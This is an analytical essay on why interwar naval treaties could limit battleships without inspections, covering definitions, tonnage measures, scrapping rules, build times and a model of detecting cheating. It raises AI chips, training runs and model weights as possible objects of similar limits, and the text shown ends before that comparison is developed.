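# Countable weapons: why battleships could be limited between the wars, and whether AI chips, training runs or model weights can be counted the same way

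## The claim that battleships could be limited because they were easy to count

Between 1922 and 1936 the largest naval powers signed three treaties limiting their warships, especially battleships. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first at Washington in February 1922. It ended a building race and led them to scrap or abandon dozens of ships. None of the treaties gave any power the right to inspect another's ships or dockyards. This was unusual, because rivals considering arms limits normally get stuck on how each would know that the others were complying.

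A common explanation for why battleships could be limited is that they were easy to count. Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, found that the United States "regarded the capital ship as easy to count and difficult to hide". *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes that line in support of a wider theory, under which limits on large warships worked because spies and newspapers could check them. Checking a rival through one's own intelligence and open sources, without inspections, is called unilateral monitoring. Robert Farley, who teaches security and diplomacy at the University of Kentucky, similarly argues in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* that the Washington treaty gained a great deal from dealing with ships that were "easy to define and hard to hide".

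If this explanation is right, it matters for AI, because anyone who wants rival states to limit AI has to say what they would count. But "easy to count" combines several claims, and the history suggests other possible causes.

### Capital ships and the building race

Capital ships were battleships, which combined the heaviest guns with thick armour, and battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but usually gave up some armour for speed. Smaller warships could not expect to survive a gun battle with one, so naval staffs compared fleets by the number and total weight of their capital ships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing to base an agreement on this comparison. In his address, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he said his naval experts thought capital ship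 tonnage a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, and he proposed to allow smaller craft in proportion to it. American officers who thought that Britain had done better out of the treaty used the same measures. One of them, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, compared 20 British ships totalling 558,950 tons with 18 American ships totalling 525,850 tons, and called the difference in tonnage practically one capital ship.

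The race that Hughes wanted to stop began in 1916, when Congress approved a programme that included sixteen capital ships. In 1919 President Wilson proposed more than 50 additional first-line vessels, which would have made the American fleet surpass the British, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history by two US Navy historians (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022). In 1920 the Japanese parliament authorised ships for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had the largest navy but a damaged economy, and by 1921 it too was planning a new generation of capital ships.

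Hughes argued that one naval programme inevitably leads to another, so the competition had to be ended, not regulated. He proposed building no new capital ships for ten years and having the three leading navies scrap or abandon 66 capital ships, totalling 1,878,043 tons according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain would keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10 (*The Spectator*, 1921).

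### What the three treaties limited

Tonnage in the treaties means standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship complete, manned and armed for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water. The terms in the table come from the treaty texts. The first text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The second and third are on NavWeaps, as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* and *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

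| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | The same five | United States, British Empire, France |
| Capital ships in total | 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy; no new keels for ten years, with named exceptions | No new keels from 1931 to 1936, except some French and Italian ones; disposal of nine older ships | No limit |
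| Each capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Unchanged | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington signatory stayed out) |
| Other warships | Totals for aircraft carriers; a ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on most other types | Totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for the United States, Britain and Japan only | Ceilings on size and guns, by type |
| Reports to the other powers | Name, date and size of each replacement capital ship and carrier | Similar reports on smaller ships, within a month of laying down and of completion | Yearly building programme, and details of each ship four months before its keel |
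| In force until | 31 December 1936 | 31 December 1936 | 31 December 1942 |

The signed Washington treaty gives 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan. These figures often appear as 500,000 and 300,000, the numbers Hughes had proposed. Somogyi and Blanton, for example, give the proposed numbers as the treaty's.

France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty without accepting its totals for smaller ships, and the sources disagree on whether France ratified the rest. UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (1930), an official record, dates both countries' ratifications to 6 November 1936, eight weeks before the treaty expired. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) describes the Washington treaty as the only mutual arms limit that France ratified between the wars. Either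 way, only three powers accepted limits on their whole surface and submarine fleets after 1930.

Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the Washington treaty two years later, and neither Japan nor Italy signed the new treaty in 1936. The powers that did sign limited the size of each battleship but no longer limited how many a country could build. This last of the three treaties nevertheless required far more reporting than the first.

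### Five properties in one phrase

The claim about counting depends on five properties. The phrases from Kaufman and Farley cover only some of them, and Coe and Vaynman describe most of the rest.

- Few: the total runs to tens, so a rival can keep a list with a name on every line. The Washington treaty did exactly this for 70 ships.
- Large: the ship, and the slipway, dock and gun works that produce it, are too big to tuck away.
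- Slow to build: the lead time, from starting work to having the weapon ready, runs to years. A rival who learns of a forbidden ship early can answer it before it sails. This guards against breakout, which means gaining a military advantage by breaking a limit faster than others can respond.
- Visible: rivals do in practice find out what is under construction.
- No civilian equivalent: the peacetime economy neither makes nor uses anything that a navy could quickly turn into the weapon. Otherwise a correct count of the weapons would still miss part of the strength behind them.

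Visibility differs from the other four because it depends on the observer as well as the ship. It requires attachés, spies, a press that prints shipyard news, and a government that does not close its yards to outsiders. Slow construction also doesn't help by itself, because observers get the full three years' warning only if they notice the work in the first month.

A ship or weapon can have some of these properties without the others, so each property can be tested separately. A large liner is big, slow to build and easy to see, but it is civilian. A submarine has no civilian counterpart, but it is small and designed to hide. Aircraft between the wars were hard to limit mainly because they had close civilian counterparts. Coe and Vaynman describe how the powers gave up on limiting air forces because factories that made commercial aircraft could switch quickly to military ones.

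Farley's "easy to define" is not among the five. Two rivals get the same number only if they agree where the category begins, what measure applies, and whether a rebuilt ship is still the same ship. A countable unit is a thing for which they have settled all this. Negotiators wrote the definition of a battleship, and they could have written it badly. Farley notes that Japan secretly built ships marginally larger than the treaty allowed, so agreeing on the number of ships did not make their weight certain.

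### Three readings of "precondition"

Calling these properties a precondition of the treaties could mean that they were necessary for agreement, sufficient for it, or just helpful. Different evidence counts against each claim.

If all five properties were necessary, a limit that rivals accepted and broadly kept on a weapon lacking one of them would count against the claim. After 1919 Allied supervisors enforced limits on Germany's army and aviation, which had few of the five properties, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed that the supervision worked. The claim is therefore plausible only for agreements without inspectors. The 1930 treaty had no inspections, yet it limited the United States and Britain to 150,000 tons of destroyers each, equal to a hundred ships of 1,500 tons, and each of the three leading navies to 52,700 tons of submarines. If the signatories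 could check those totals, or did not much mind that they couldn't, even the narrower claim is doubtful.

If the five properties were sufficient, rivals would agree to limit every weapon that has them. A single countable weapon that nobody managed to limit refutes this, and Hughes gave an example in his opening speech. The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 both took up arms limitation but produced only resolutions, and Germany was absolutely opposed in 1907. Battleships were no harder to count in 1907, or in 1934 when Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, than they were in 1921.

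A more careful version of the claim is that these properties are enough once governments already want a limit. Germany's refusal does not contradict this. The 1968 study for the arms control agency attributes the wish for a limit mainly to the cost of building and to public opinion. Coe and Vaynman come nearest to this version, but they also treat monitoring as necessary. In their model, two states reach a deal without inspections if and only if unilateral monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Evidence against their model would be two governments that both wanted a limit and could see each other's ships well enough, but still failed to agree.

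Farley's wording fits the weakest reading, that countability made agreement easier or steered it towards one kind of ship. This reading is the hardest to refute, but it is easy to accept too quickly. The size that made battleships hard to hide also made them very expensive, so a finance ministry with no interest in verification would have picked the same ships to cut. Somogyi and Blanton put financial concerns first among the motives for the conference. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions that states have already made, in which case countability would have done little more than help negotiators draft the text. There was also a wider political bargain. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Britain and Japan gave up their alliance in return for a four-power pact. The Washington treaty itself froze fortifications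 across much of the Pacific.

To separate cost from countability, we can look at what negotiators said about the weapons they left out. Kaufman, as quoted by Coe and Vaynman, reports that the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. That reason concerns counting rather than money, so it gives the weakest reading some support. Evidence that the Americans would have left aircraft unlimited anyway, for reasons of cost or advantage, would remove most of that support.

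If the five properties were necessary, an AI object that lacks one of them cannot be limited without inspectors. If they only helped, a limit on that object would be harder or more expensive to keep, and the question becomes what could make up for the missing property.

### The AI objects and their unit of measure

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Its developers set these numbers by training, in which computers adjust them automatically using data. Four things connected with such models might be counted.

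- An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models.
- A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses large numbers of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need.
- A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model.
- Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model.

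Chips and data centres are physical objects, as ships were. A training run is an event and may leave little for an outsider to inspect afterwards. Model weights are information, and a copy works as well as the original.

The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a slow chip that runs for long enough can do as many FLOP as a fast one. A rule might set a threshold in either unit, above which a run or a chip would count, much as the Washington treaty set one for new capital ships at 10,000 tons or an 8-inch gun.

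## How the treaties turned warships into numbers

To get the same count of battleships, two rivals need a shared definition, a shared measure and a rule for rebuilt ships. They also need a rule for where one unit ends and the next begins, including when steel in a yard becomes a ship. If the limit forces reductions, they must also agree on when a ship stops counting.

Being discrete, which means coming in separate units, is different from being measurable, which means having an agreed size. Fuel oil is measurable but not discrete. Battleships are discrete, but in 1921 the naval powers did not all weigh them the same way.

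### Seventy names and a definition

For ships that already existed, the Washington negotiators mostly avoided the problem of definition by listing them by name. The treaty lists 18 American ships, 22 British, and 10 each for France, Italy and Japan. John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, gave the total as 70 ships and 1,786,390 tons in his report to his government, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922). With a few named exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship that was not on the list. Nobody could then argue about whether the *Maryland* was a capital ship. But a count of names ignores differences in size, so Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, and Italy's *Regina Elena*, at 12,600, each counted as one ship.

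The definition applied only to ships "hereafter built", which could not be listed in advance. A new warship counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches, unless it was an aircraft carrier. An aircraft carrier had to exceed 10,000 tons and be designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. A 9,000-ton carrier therefore fell into neither category, and a country could build one without using any of its carrier tonnage. The 1930 treaty closed this gap by counting a carrier "whatever its displacement".

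When the negotiators of 1930 moved on to smaller ships, they needed much longer definitions than the one sentence that had covered capital ships. According to the text on NavWeaps, a surface warship of 600 tons or less was exempt. One between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, no torpedoes and a designed speed of 20 knots or less.

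The treaty's tonnage totals limited "replacement tonnage", the size of the fleets once new ships had replaced the old ones, which for the three largest navies would take until 1942. When the treaty came into force, Britain's listed ships exceeded its total by more than 55,000 tons. The list was therefore the main limit on the fleets in the 1920s.

For the three largest navies, the tonnage totals were also ship counts. The Japanese replacement table (ibiblio copy) lists future ships as letters, each standing for one ship of 35,000 tons. The nine letters from A to I make 315,000 tons, which was Japan's total, and fifteen such ships make the 525,000 tons allowed to Britain and to the United States. France and Italy accepted a limit on total tonnage but not a fixed number of ships. In the French table, from the National Library of New Zealand, the number of new ships is "not fixed", and France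 reserved the right to divide its tonnage as it liked. Its 175,000 tons could become five ships of 35,000 tons or seven of 25,000.

### What a ton meant

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and rises as the crew loads fuel and stores. Navies quoted displacement under different loads. In December 1921, Hughes announced that Britain could build two new ships of 35,000 "legend" tons, the British measure, and added that this meant 37,000 tons by American calculations, according to Press Association's *Smaller Navies*. For new ships, the final treaty used standard displacement, which left out fuel, and a ton of 2,240 pounds. A navy that wanted to cross the Pacific could therefore build larger fuel tanks without the fuel counting toward its treaty tonnage.

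Completed ships kept their ratings under each country's own system, so the 70 tonnages on the list are not strictly comparable. The French and Italian figures are in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than the tons used for the other ships. Salmond's grand total adds all the figures without converting them, which makes it about 6,400 tons too high.

The British ratings made a larger difference. Hughes's December statement listed Britain's eventual fleet of 20 ships at 582,050 tons, and the treaty listed the same ships at 558,950. The gap apparently comes from switching between American and British ways of weighing them. It cut Britain's margin over the United States from 56,200 tons to 33,100. The American officers who complained that Britain had come out about one capital ship ahead were using the smaller figure. The powers did not agree to rate every warship, old or new, in its standard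 condition until 1930.

Even an agreed measure can be hard to check from outside. The treaty required each power to report the length, beam (width) and draught (depth in the water) of every new capital ship. Thirty-five cubic feet of sea water weigh one ton, so a hull 700 feet long, 100 feet wide and 30 feet deep would displace 60,000 tons if it were a rectangular box. Real hulls taper, so they fill only part of that box. A hull that filled 55 per cent of it would displace 33,000 tons, and one that filled 60 per cent would displace 36,000, over the limit. The powers did not have to report that percentage. A rival could therefore have detected a large misstatement from the published dimensions, but not a small one, and some governments later declared false tonnages.

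### When a ship stopped counting

The scrapping rules had two stages. In the first, the owner had to make the ship incapable of further warlike service by removing or destroying:

- all guns, and the revolving parts of the turrets;
- the machinery that worked the gun mountings;
- the range-finders and other instruments for aiming;
- ammunition, mines, torpedoes and torpedo tubes;
- the wireless equipment;
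- everything used to operate aircraft;
- either the main engines, or the armoured conning tower and all the side armour.

In the second stage the owner had to sink the ship, break it up, or convert it permanently into a target. Breaking up a ship meant destroying or removing its machinery, boilers, armour and hull plating. Each power could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time.

Navies had six months to complete the first stage for ships that had to be disposed of immediately and eighteen months to complete both stages, counted from the treaty's entry into force. The British print, H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), dates the exchange of ratifications to 17 August 1923, so the final deadline was February 1925. The US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a gunnery target in November 1924,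 three months before the deadline, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*.

The deadline for disabling a ship due for replacement was counted from the completion of its successor, so a navy could have kept both ships by never quite finishing the new one. To prevent this, the negotiators added that if the new ship was late, work on disabling the old one had to begin within four years of laying the new keel.

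Other rules limited changes to ships in service. A country could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to a ship, but with a few exceptions could not change its side armour or main guns. If a ship sank by accident, the country could replace it immediately, so the right to the tonnage belonged to the country rather than to the particular ship.

Some ships were neither scrapped nor kept in their original role. The treaty let each power build large aircraft carriers from up to two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. The 1930 treaty let Japan keep the old battlecruiser *Hiei* for training. Japan had to remove the ship's main armour belt and any boilers beyond those needed for 18 knots, but could keep three gun turrets.

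### Hughes's proposal as a sum

In November 1921 Hughes had to put a number on what each country would give up, including ships only partly built. The figures below are based on his itemised proposal, which the US Senate printed with Harding's and Hughes's addresses, and they count new ships at their completed tonnage.

| | New ships | Older ships | Tons given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 ships, 618,000 tons | 15 ships, 227,740 tons | 845,740 |
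| Britain | 4 ships, 172,000 tons | 19 ships, 411,375 tons | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 ships, 289,100 tons | 10 ships, 159,828 tons | 448,928 |
| Total | 26 ships, 1,079,100 tons | 44 ships, 798,943 tons | 1,878,043 |

The tonnage matches the total Hughes announced, but the number of ships does not. The table lists 70, while Hughes said 66, the number Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) reported the next day. The missing four are probably the new British ships, which seem to be included in his tonnage but not in his count. Someone might have hesitated to count them, since the naval history site Navy General Board describes them as technically under construction but essentially still on paper. In its account, Britain formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference to have something to bargain with, and the Treasury had no intention of paying for them.

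The Japanese figures have the same problem. Hughes counted two of the seven new ships in full, though they had no keels yet, only some assembled material. He did not count eight more that Japan had planned but not started. Some of the 19 older British ships had already gone for scrap.

Hughes used another rule to set the ratio between the fleets. In a telegram of November 1921, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that his experts had counted a ship under construction according to how much of it was finished. On that basis, he wrote, the ratio of American to Japanese strength was closer to 10 to 5 than to the 10 to 6 he was offering. The unfinished battleship *Washington* therefore added only part of its 32,600 tons to American strength, though all of it counted toward the tonnage the United States offered to give up.

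The negotiators would have found it hard to agree on how complete an unfinished ship was. Hughes said in a December statement that the *Washington* and its sister ship *Colorado* were about 90 per cent complete, but the Naval History and Heritage Command puts the *Washington* at nearly 76 per cent when work stopped two months later.

A different rule about when a ship begins would have allowed fleets twice as large. According to an account from Kansas State University, the US Navy's senior advisory board wanted the three powers to go on completing ships, largely on the basis of keels already laid. The American and British fleets would have grown to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000. Hughes proposed the same ratio at half the tonnage.

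The signed treaty relied on each power's mandatory reports of when its government authorised a ship, when the yard laid the keel and when the yard finished the ship. Hughes had also wanted to ban making parts of capital ships before authorisation, but the treaty's replacement rules do not include this ban.

### Was the *Mutsu* finished?

Hughes's plan spared one brand-new ship in each of the three largest navies and scrapped nearly everything still under construction. It listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as launched, meaning afloat but incomplete, and therefore due for scrapping. Japanese newspapers replied that the ship was already in commission and so had the same status as the new American ship that the plan spared, according to Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. MaritimeQuest's *Mutsu data* (2007) supports them, giving the commissioning date as 24 October 1921, nineteen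 days before the conference opened. This should not have been a great surprise, since a written answer to the British Parliament that February, in Hansard (1921), had given the middle of the year as the expected completion date.

A navy can commission a ship while workmen are still aboard, so commissioning doesn't quite prove that a ship is finished. The negotiators had no agreed test of completion, but they didn't need one, because Japan would not give the ship up and they bargained instead over what the other countries should get in return.

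If Japan kept the *Mutsu*, it would have two battleships whose designs drew on lessons from the Battle of Jutland, the main clash of the British and German fleets in 1916. The United States had one, and Britain had only the *Hood*, which designers had altered partway to apply those lessons. Austen Chamberlain later told the House of Commons that the *Mutsu* made "a considerable difference in the efficiency" of the Japanese fleet (Hansard, 1922). Balfour, who led the British delegation, asked for two of the very large ships Britain had on order. Hughes refused because their size would upset the balance of tonnage, and the two men settled on ships of 35,000 tons each.

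The final terms were:

- Japan kept the *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) and gave up the older *Settsu*.
- The United States completed two more ships of 32,600 tons and scrapped two of 20,000. It still had 18 ships, but their tonnage rose from 500,650 to 525,850.
- Britain built two new ships of 35,000 tons and scrapped four older ones totalling 91,500. Its fleet fell from 22 ships to 20, and from 580,450 tons to 558,950.

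The dispute over one ship had thus added four modern battleships, totalling 135,200 tons, to the British and American fleets. In exchange, the two countries gave up six older ships totalling 131,500 tons, so their combined fleets ended up two ships smaller and only 3,700 tons heavier. But the fleets were considerably stronger, which neither the number of ships nor the tonnage showed.

The December settlement also raised the eventual ceilings 5 per cent above those in Hughes's plan. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), puts the tonnage finally given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Of the three, only Britain gave up more than Hughes had asked, and the difference was slight.

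### Building up to the line

Hughes had also proposed a combined limit on cruisers and destroyers of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. This failed because Britain wanted to abolish submarines and, when the others refused, would not accept any limit on the number of ships available to hunt them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build.

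This gave navies a strong reason to build up to the limit. A cruiser of 12,000 tons would have counted as a capital ship. The largest navies could not lay down capital ships before 1931, and after that the cruiser would have taken up tonnage that an admiral would rather use for a battleship. A much smaller cruiser was legal but risked meeting a foreign one of the maximum size. During the 1920s all five signatories laid down cruisers with 8-inch guns and a nominal displacement at or near 10,000 tons: the British Kent class, the American Pensacola, the Japanese Myoko, the French Duquesne and the Italian Trento. Cruisers had been growing before the treaty, and Britain already had some of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, but growth alone is unlikely to have brought five navies to the same gun and the same weight.

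The 1930 treaty added cruiser totals for the three largest navies and divided cruisers into two groups by whether their guns exceeded 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the Mogami class, large cruisers that each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States with the Brooklyn class, large cruisers that each carried fifteen 6-inch guns.

Germany found a different gap. It had not signed the Washington treaty, but the Versailles peace treaty of 1919 limited replacements for its old battleships to 10,000 tons. In 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, the first of three ships with six 11-inch guns and a declared displacement of 10,000 tons, though the real figure was higher. The *Deutschland* had the declared weight of a cruiser, but its guns alone made it a capital ship under the Washington definition.

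The *Deutschland* was therefore easy to classify under the definition, but that did little to restrain Germany or reassure anyone else. The ship had far heavier guns than any treaty cruiser and was faster than most battleships, so a rival could not counter it simply by having more cruisers or battleships. France used some of its replacement tonnage to build the *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of about 26,500 tons. The powers that signed the 1936 treaty tried to prevent more ships like the *Deutschland* by leaving a gap in the permitted sizes. They agreed that until the end of 1942 they would lay down no new cruiser above 8,000 tons and no new battleship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons.

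## Few, large and slow to build: what a secret battleship could have gained

The Washington treaty allowed each navy so few battleships that one more, built in secret, would have noticeably strengthened a fleet. But a battleship took years to build, so rivals would have had time to find out and start building their own. Both facts affected whether cheating was worthwhile, and some of the arithmetic is in the cheat's favour.

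### What one extra ship was worth

A new battleship of the maximum size, 35,000 tons, equalled 6.7 per cent of the American or British battleship allowance, 11 per cent of the Japanese and 20 per cent of the French or Italian. Navies had even fewer carriers. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States allows 135,000 tons of carriers each to the United States and Britain, 81,000 to Japan and 60,000 each to France and Italy, and normally limits each carrier to 27,000 tons. A hidden carrier of that size would have added 20 per cent to the American total, a third to the Japanese and 45 per cent to the French.

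Small numbers make it easy to keep a list, but they also make each omission matter more. One hidden battleship would have added 6.7 per cent to a fleet of fifteen. To add the same share to a fleet of a hundred destroyers, roughly what the 1930 treaty allowed Britain and the United States, a navy had to hide about seven. Suppose each destroyer had a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, independently of the others. The chance of all seven escaping would have been only 48 per cent. On that assumption, a limit on battleships was easier to police than a limit on destroyers only if a single battleship had less than a 48 per cent chance of staying hidden. A battleship's size probably kept its chance far below that, which would have more than offset the disadvantage of small numbers.

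The size of battleships also made exact ratios hard to reach. Japan was supposed to have 60 per cent of American strength, but the ships it kept in 1922 came to 57 per cent of the eventual American tonnage. It was about 14,000 tons short, and nobody built modern battleships that small. One more 35,000-ton ship would have taken Japan to 64 per cent.

The treaty's long-term allowances avoided this problem because each came to a whole number of 35,000-ton ships (15, 9 or 5). Smaller fleets of equal-sized ships could not have kept all the ratios, since 15, 9 and 5 have no common factor. If the American fleet had been cut to ten ships, Japan could have had six, but France and Italy would have been entitled to three and a third.

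The three largest navies were due to reach 15, 15 and 9 ships in 1936, and the 1930 treaty brought the reduction forward by disposing of nine old ships. By the 1922 ratings, Japan then had almost exactly 60 per cent of American tonnage but nearly 64 per cent of British. Britain and the United States had the same number of ships, but the British fleet was 25,750 tons lighter, the weight of one of its older battleships. A secret ship would thus have shifted the balance by roughly as much as the differences in tonnage that governments had already openly accepted.

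### The replacement clock

The treaty let a navy replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion, and lay the new keel no earlier than 17 years after. This stopped a government from building successors early and then finding reasons to keep the old ships too. It also meant every government knew in advance when the others could lay new keels. In the Japanese table on ibiblio, the battlecruiser *Kongo* was due for scrapping in 1934, so Japan could start its successor in 1931. At the end of 1933 Japan could have had three capital ships under construction. The American and British tables, also on ibiblio, allowed five each. Any further keel would have broken the treaty, whatever the owner called the ship.

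These tables allowed three years from laying the keel to completing the ship. The Italian table, in a scan from the National Library of New Zealand, allowed four. The ten-year ban on laying new keels ran until November 1931. *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which Britain gained in the *Mutsu* settlement, were the main exception for the three largest navies. France and Italy could start replacements in 1927 and 1929.

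### How long a battleship took

| Ship | Country | Keel laid | Commissioned | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nelson* | Britain | 28 December 1922 | 10 September 1927 | 56 |
| *Bismarck* | Germany | 1 July 1936 | 24 August 1940 | 50 |
| *King George V* | Britain | 1 January 1937 | 11 December 1940 | 47 |
| *North Carolina* | United States | 27 October 1937 | 9 April 1941 | 41 |
| *Yamato* | Japan | 4 November 1937 | 16 December 1941 | 49 |

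All five ships took longer to build than the treaty's three years, and the average was about four. The British table listed *Nelson* for completion in 1925, but it entered service in 1927. Four of the ships were built partly in wartime or under the threat of war, when governments were in a hurry but shipyards had a lot of other work.

Work also started well before the keel was laid. Designers began work on the *King George V*'s four-gun turret in October 1935, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. In July 1936 Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the Commons that he was ordering two battleships immediately, although the full specifications would not be ready until October. He wanted the keels laid in January 1937, the earliest date the Washington treaty allowed (Hansard (1936)). According to a December 1936 newspaper report,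 *New Battleships* (Papers Past), both ships were expected to be ready by the spring of 1940. The *King George V* entered service in December 1940, more than five years after designers began work on its turrets.

### What set the pace

A yard builds a hull on a slipway, a sloping berth from which it later launches the ship. A battleship needed a very large slipway and could occupy it for two years or more. After the launch, the yard fitted out the ship afloat and could lay another keel on the slipway. Docks also limited how large a ship Britain could build in response to a bigger foreign one. In 1938 the professional head of the Royal Navy pointed out that no home yard could dock a ship more than 110 feet wide, according to Navy General Board.

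Side armour could be more than a foot thick. Steelworks had to forge each plate and harden its outer face in special furnaces, and they sold almost all of this armour to navies.

The heavy guns and their mountings were often the slowest part of a battleship to build. A mounting is the revolving structure that carries the guns, together with the machinery that aims them and lifts the shells. Navy General Board calls the time needed to make heavy guns the practical bottleneck when Britain wanted to build more battleships in 1936 and 1937. Small design changes could also cause delays. When the designers of the *King George V* replaced one of its four-gun turrets with a two-gun turret, they had no two-gun design ready, and Naval Gazing puts the delay at nine months.

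NavWeaps reports that even the 5.25-inch mountings for the secondary guns were difficult to manufacture, and that the *King George V* class had priority for them. The navy completed two cruisers with smaller guns instead, and three others with eight 5.25-inch guns rather than ten.

The treaty had a gap at this bottleneck. A country disposing of a ship had to remove its guns but could store them instead of destroying them, and the treaty did not limit how many it stored. Britain had four twin 15-inch mountings at Devonport, left over from two large cruisers that it had turned into aircraft carriers. In April 1937 some in the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, suggested building an extra battleship around them. A government planning to break the treaty could have legally stored the part of its next battleship that took longest to build.

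### Fifteen years with almost no battleships

The 1930 treaty, as reproduced on NavWeaps, barred the three largest navies from starting replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936. Under the 1922 tables they could have started 26 in those years (ten American, ten British and six Japanese), totaling up to 910,000 tons. The navies kept the right to build these ships, so each had a backlog it could start on as soon as the treaties expired.

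In December 1935 a minister told the Commons that only two capital ships of post-war design had been completed anywhere, both of them British (Hansard (1935)). Another eight were being built or planned abroad. He left out Germany's three ships of the *Deutschland* class.

Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, found that a shortage of naval contracts was the main cause of the Clyde warship yards' financial trouble, though only Beardmore's failed. Hoare told the Commons in 1936 that, after ten years without capital ship work, few firms could take his orders and yards needed time to adapt. He placed the orders before agreeing a price, and the MP Mr Bevan asked whether the small number of builders would push prices up.

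Historians disagree about how far the decline went. *Planning and Profits*, a history of British naval manufacture from 1918 to 1941, describes an "unquestionable decline of private manufacturing capability". Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, challenges the traditional account of decline and finds both strengths and weaknesses in the industry. Britain finished all five battleships of its 1936 and 1937 programmes by 1942, so it could still build several at once.

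Money also limited the pace of building. According to the British official history of war production, on ibiblio, the Admiralty asked to build as many ships in 1938 as in 1937. The Chancellor of the Exchequer objected that the programme cost too much, was more than industry could manage and would hurt merchant shipbuilding. The Cabinet decided that the question must be settled on financial grounds, so it is hard to tell how much faster Britain could have built if its government had been willing to pay.

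The building holiday slowed a cheat as well as its rivals, since Japanese yards had no new battleships to work on either. But the cheat could choose when to begin, and could reopen a gun shop a year or two before it laid a keel, while its rivals would start preparing only when they noticed.

### Why slow weapons tempt less

The mathematical model of Coe and Vaynman shows how slow construction made cheating on large warships less attractive. In each period, a government that cheats pays a cost *k* and has a chance λ of finishing the weapon. If it does not finish, its rival has a chance τ of spotting the work. *S* is the value that the two sides would lose if the agreement collapsed. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than it would be after the agreement collapsed without it. A discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later gains and losses count for less. Their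 condition for an agreement without inspections is then

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the cheating becomes known in that period, because the rival spots it or because the weapon is finished, multiplied by what the cheat would then lose. The right side is the chance of success multiplied by the gain, minus the cost.

*G* is larger when a fleet has few ships, because each ship is a bigger share of the total. Large ships cost more and are more likely to be detected. Slow building lowers λ, so each period of work brings a smaller expected gain, while the rival's chance of detecting the work stays the same.

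The effect can be large. We ignore the cost and the discount here, and assume the rival has a 5 per cent chance of spotting the work each month. If the weapon takes 48 months on average, the agreement survives as long as *G* is no more than 3.35 times *S*. If it takes six months, the limit falls to 1.25 times *S*. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody knows the true chance of detection.

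The model leaves out a delay that mattered for battleships. It treats invasion, sanctions and building more weapons as equivalent responses, and assumes the rival can react soon after it learns of the cheating. But a rival that responded by building its own battleship needed about four years to finish it.

### A secret ship, year by year

Suppose Japan has its 9 battleships and the United States its 15, and Japan secretly starts building a tenth battleship. Each country needs four years to build one, and the United States starts building another on the day it finds out.

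| Years since the secret keel | The Americans find out after one year | The Americans find out after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Japan starts its ship; 9 ships to 15 | Japan starts its ship; 9 to 15 |
| 1 | The United States starts its own; 9 to 15 | Nobody has noticed; 9 to 15 |
| 2 | Both are building; 9 to 15 | Nobody has noticed; 9 to 15 |
| 3 | Both are building; 9 to 15 | The United States starts its own; 9 to 15 |
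| 4 | Japan's ship is ready; 10 to 15 | Japan's ship is ready; 10 to 15 |
| 5 | The American ship is ready; 10 to 16 | 10 to 15 |
| 6 | 10 to 16 | 10 to 15 |
| 7 | 10 to 16 | The American ship is ready; 10 to 16 |

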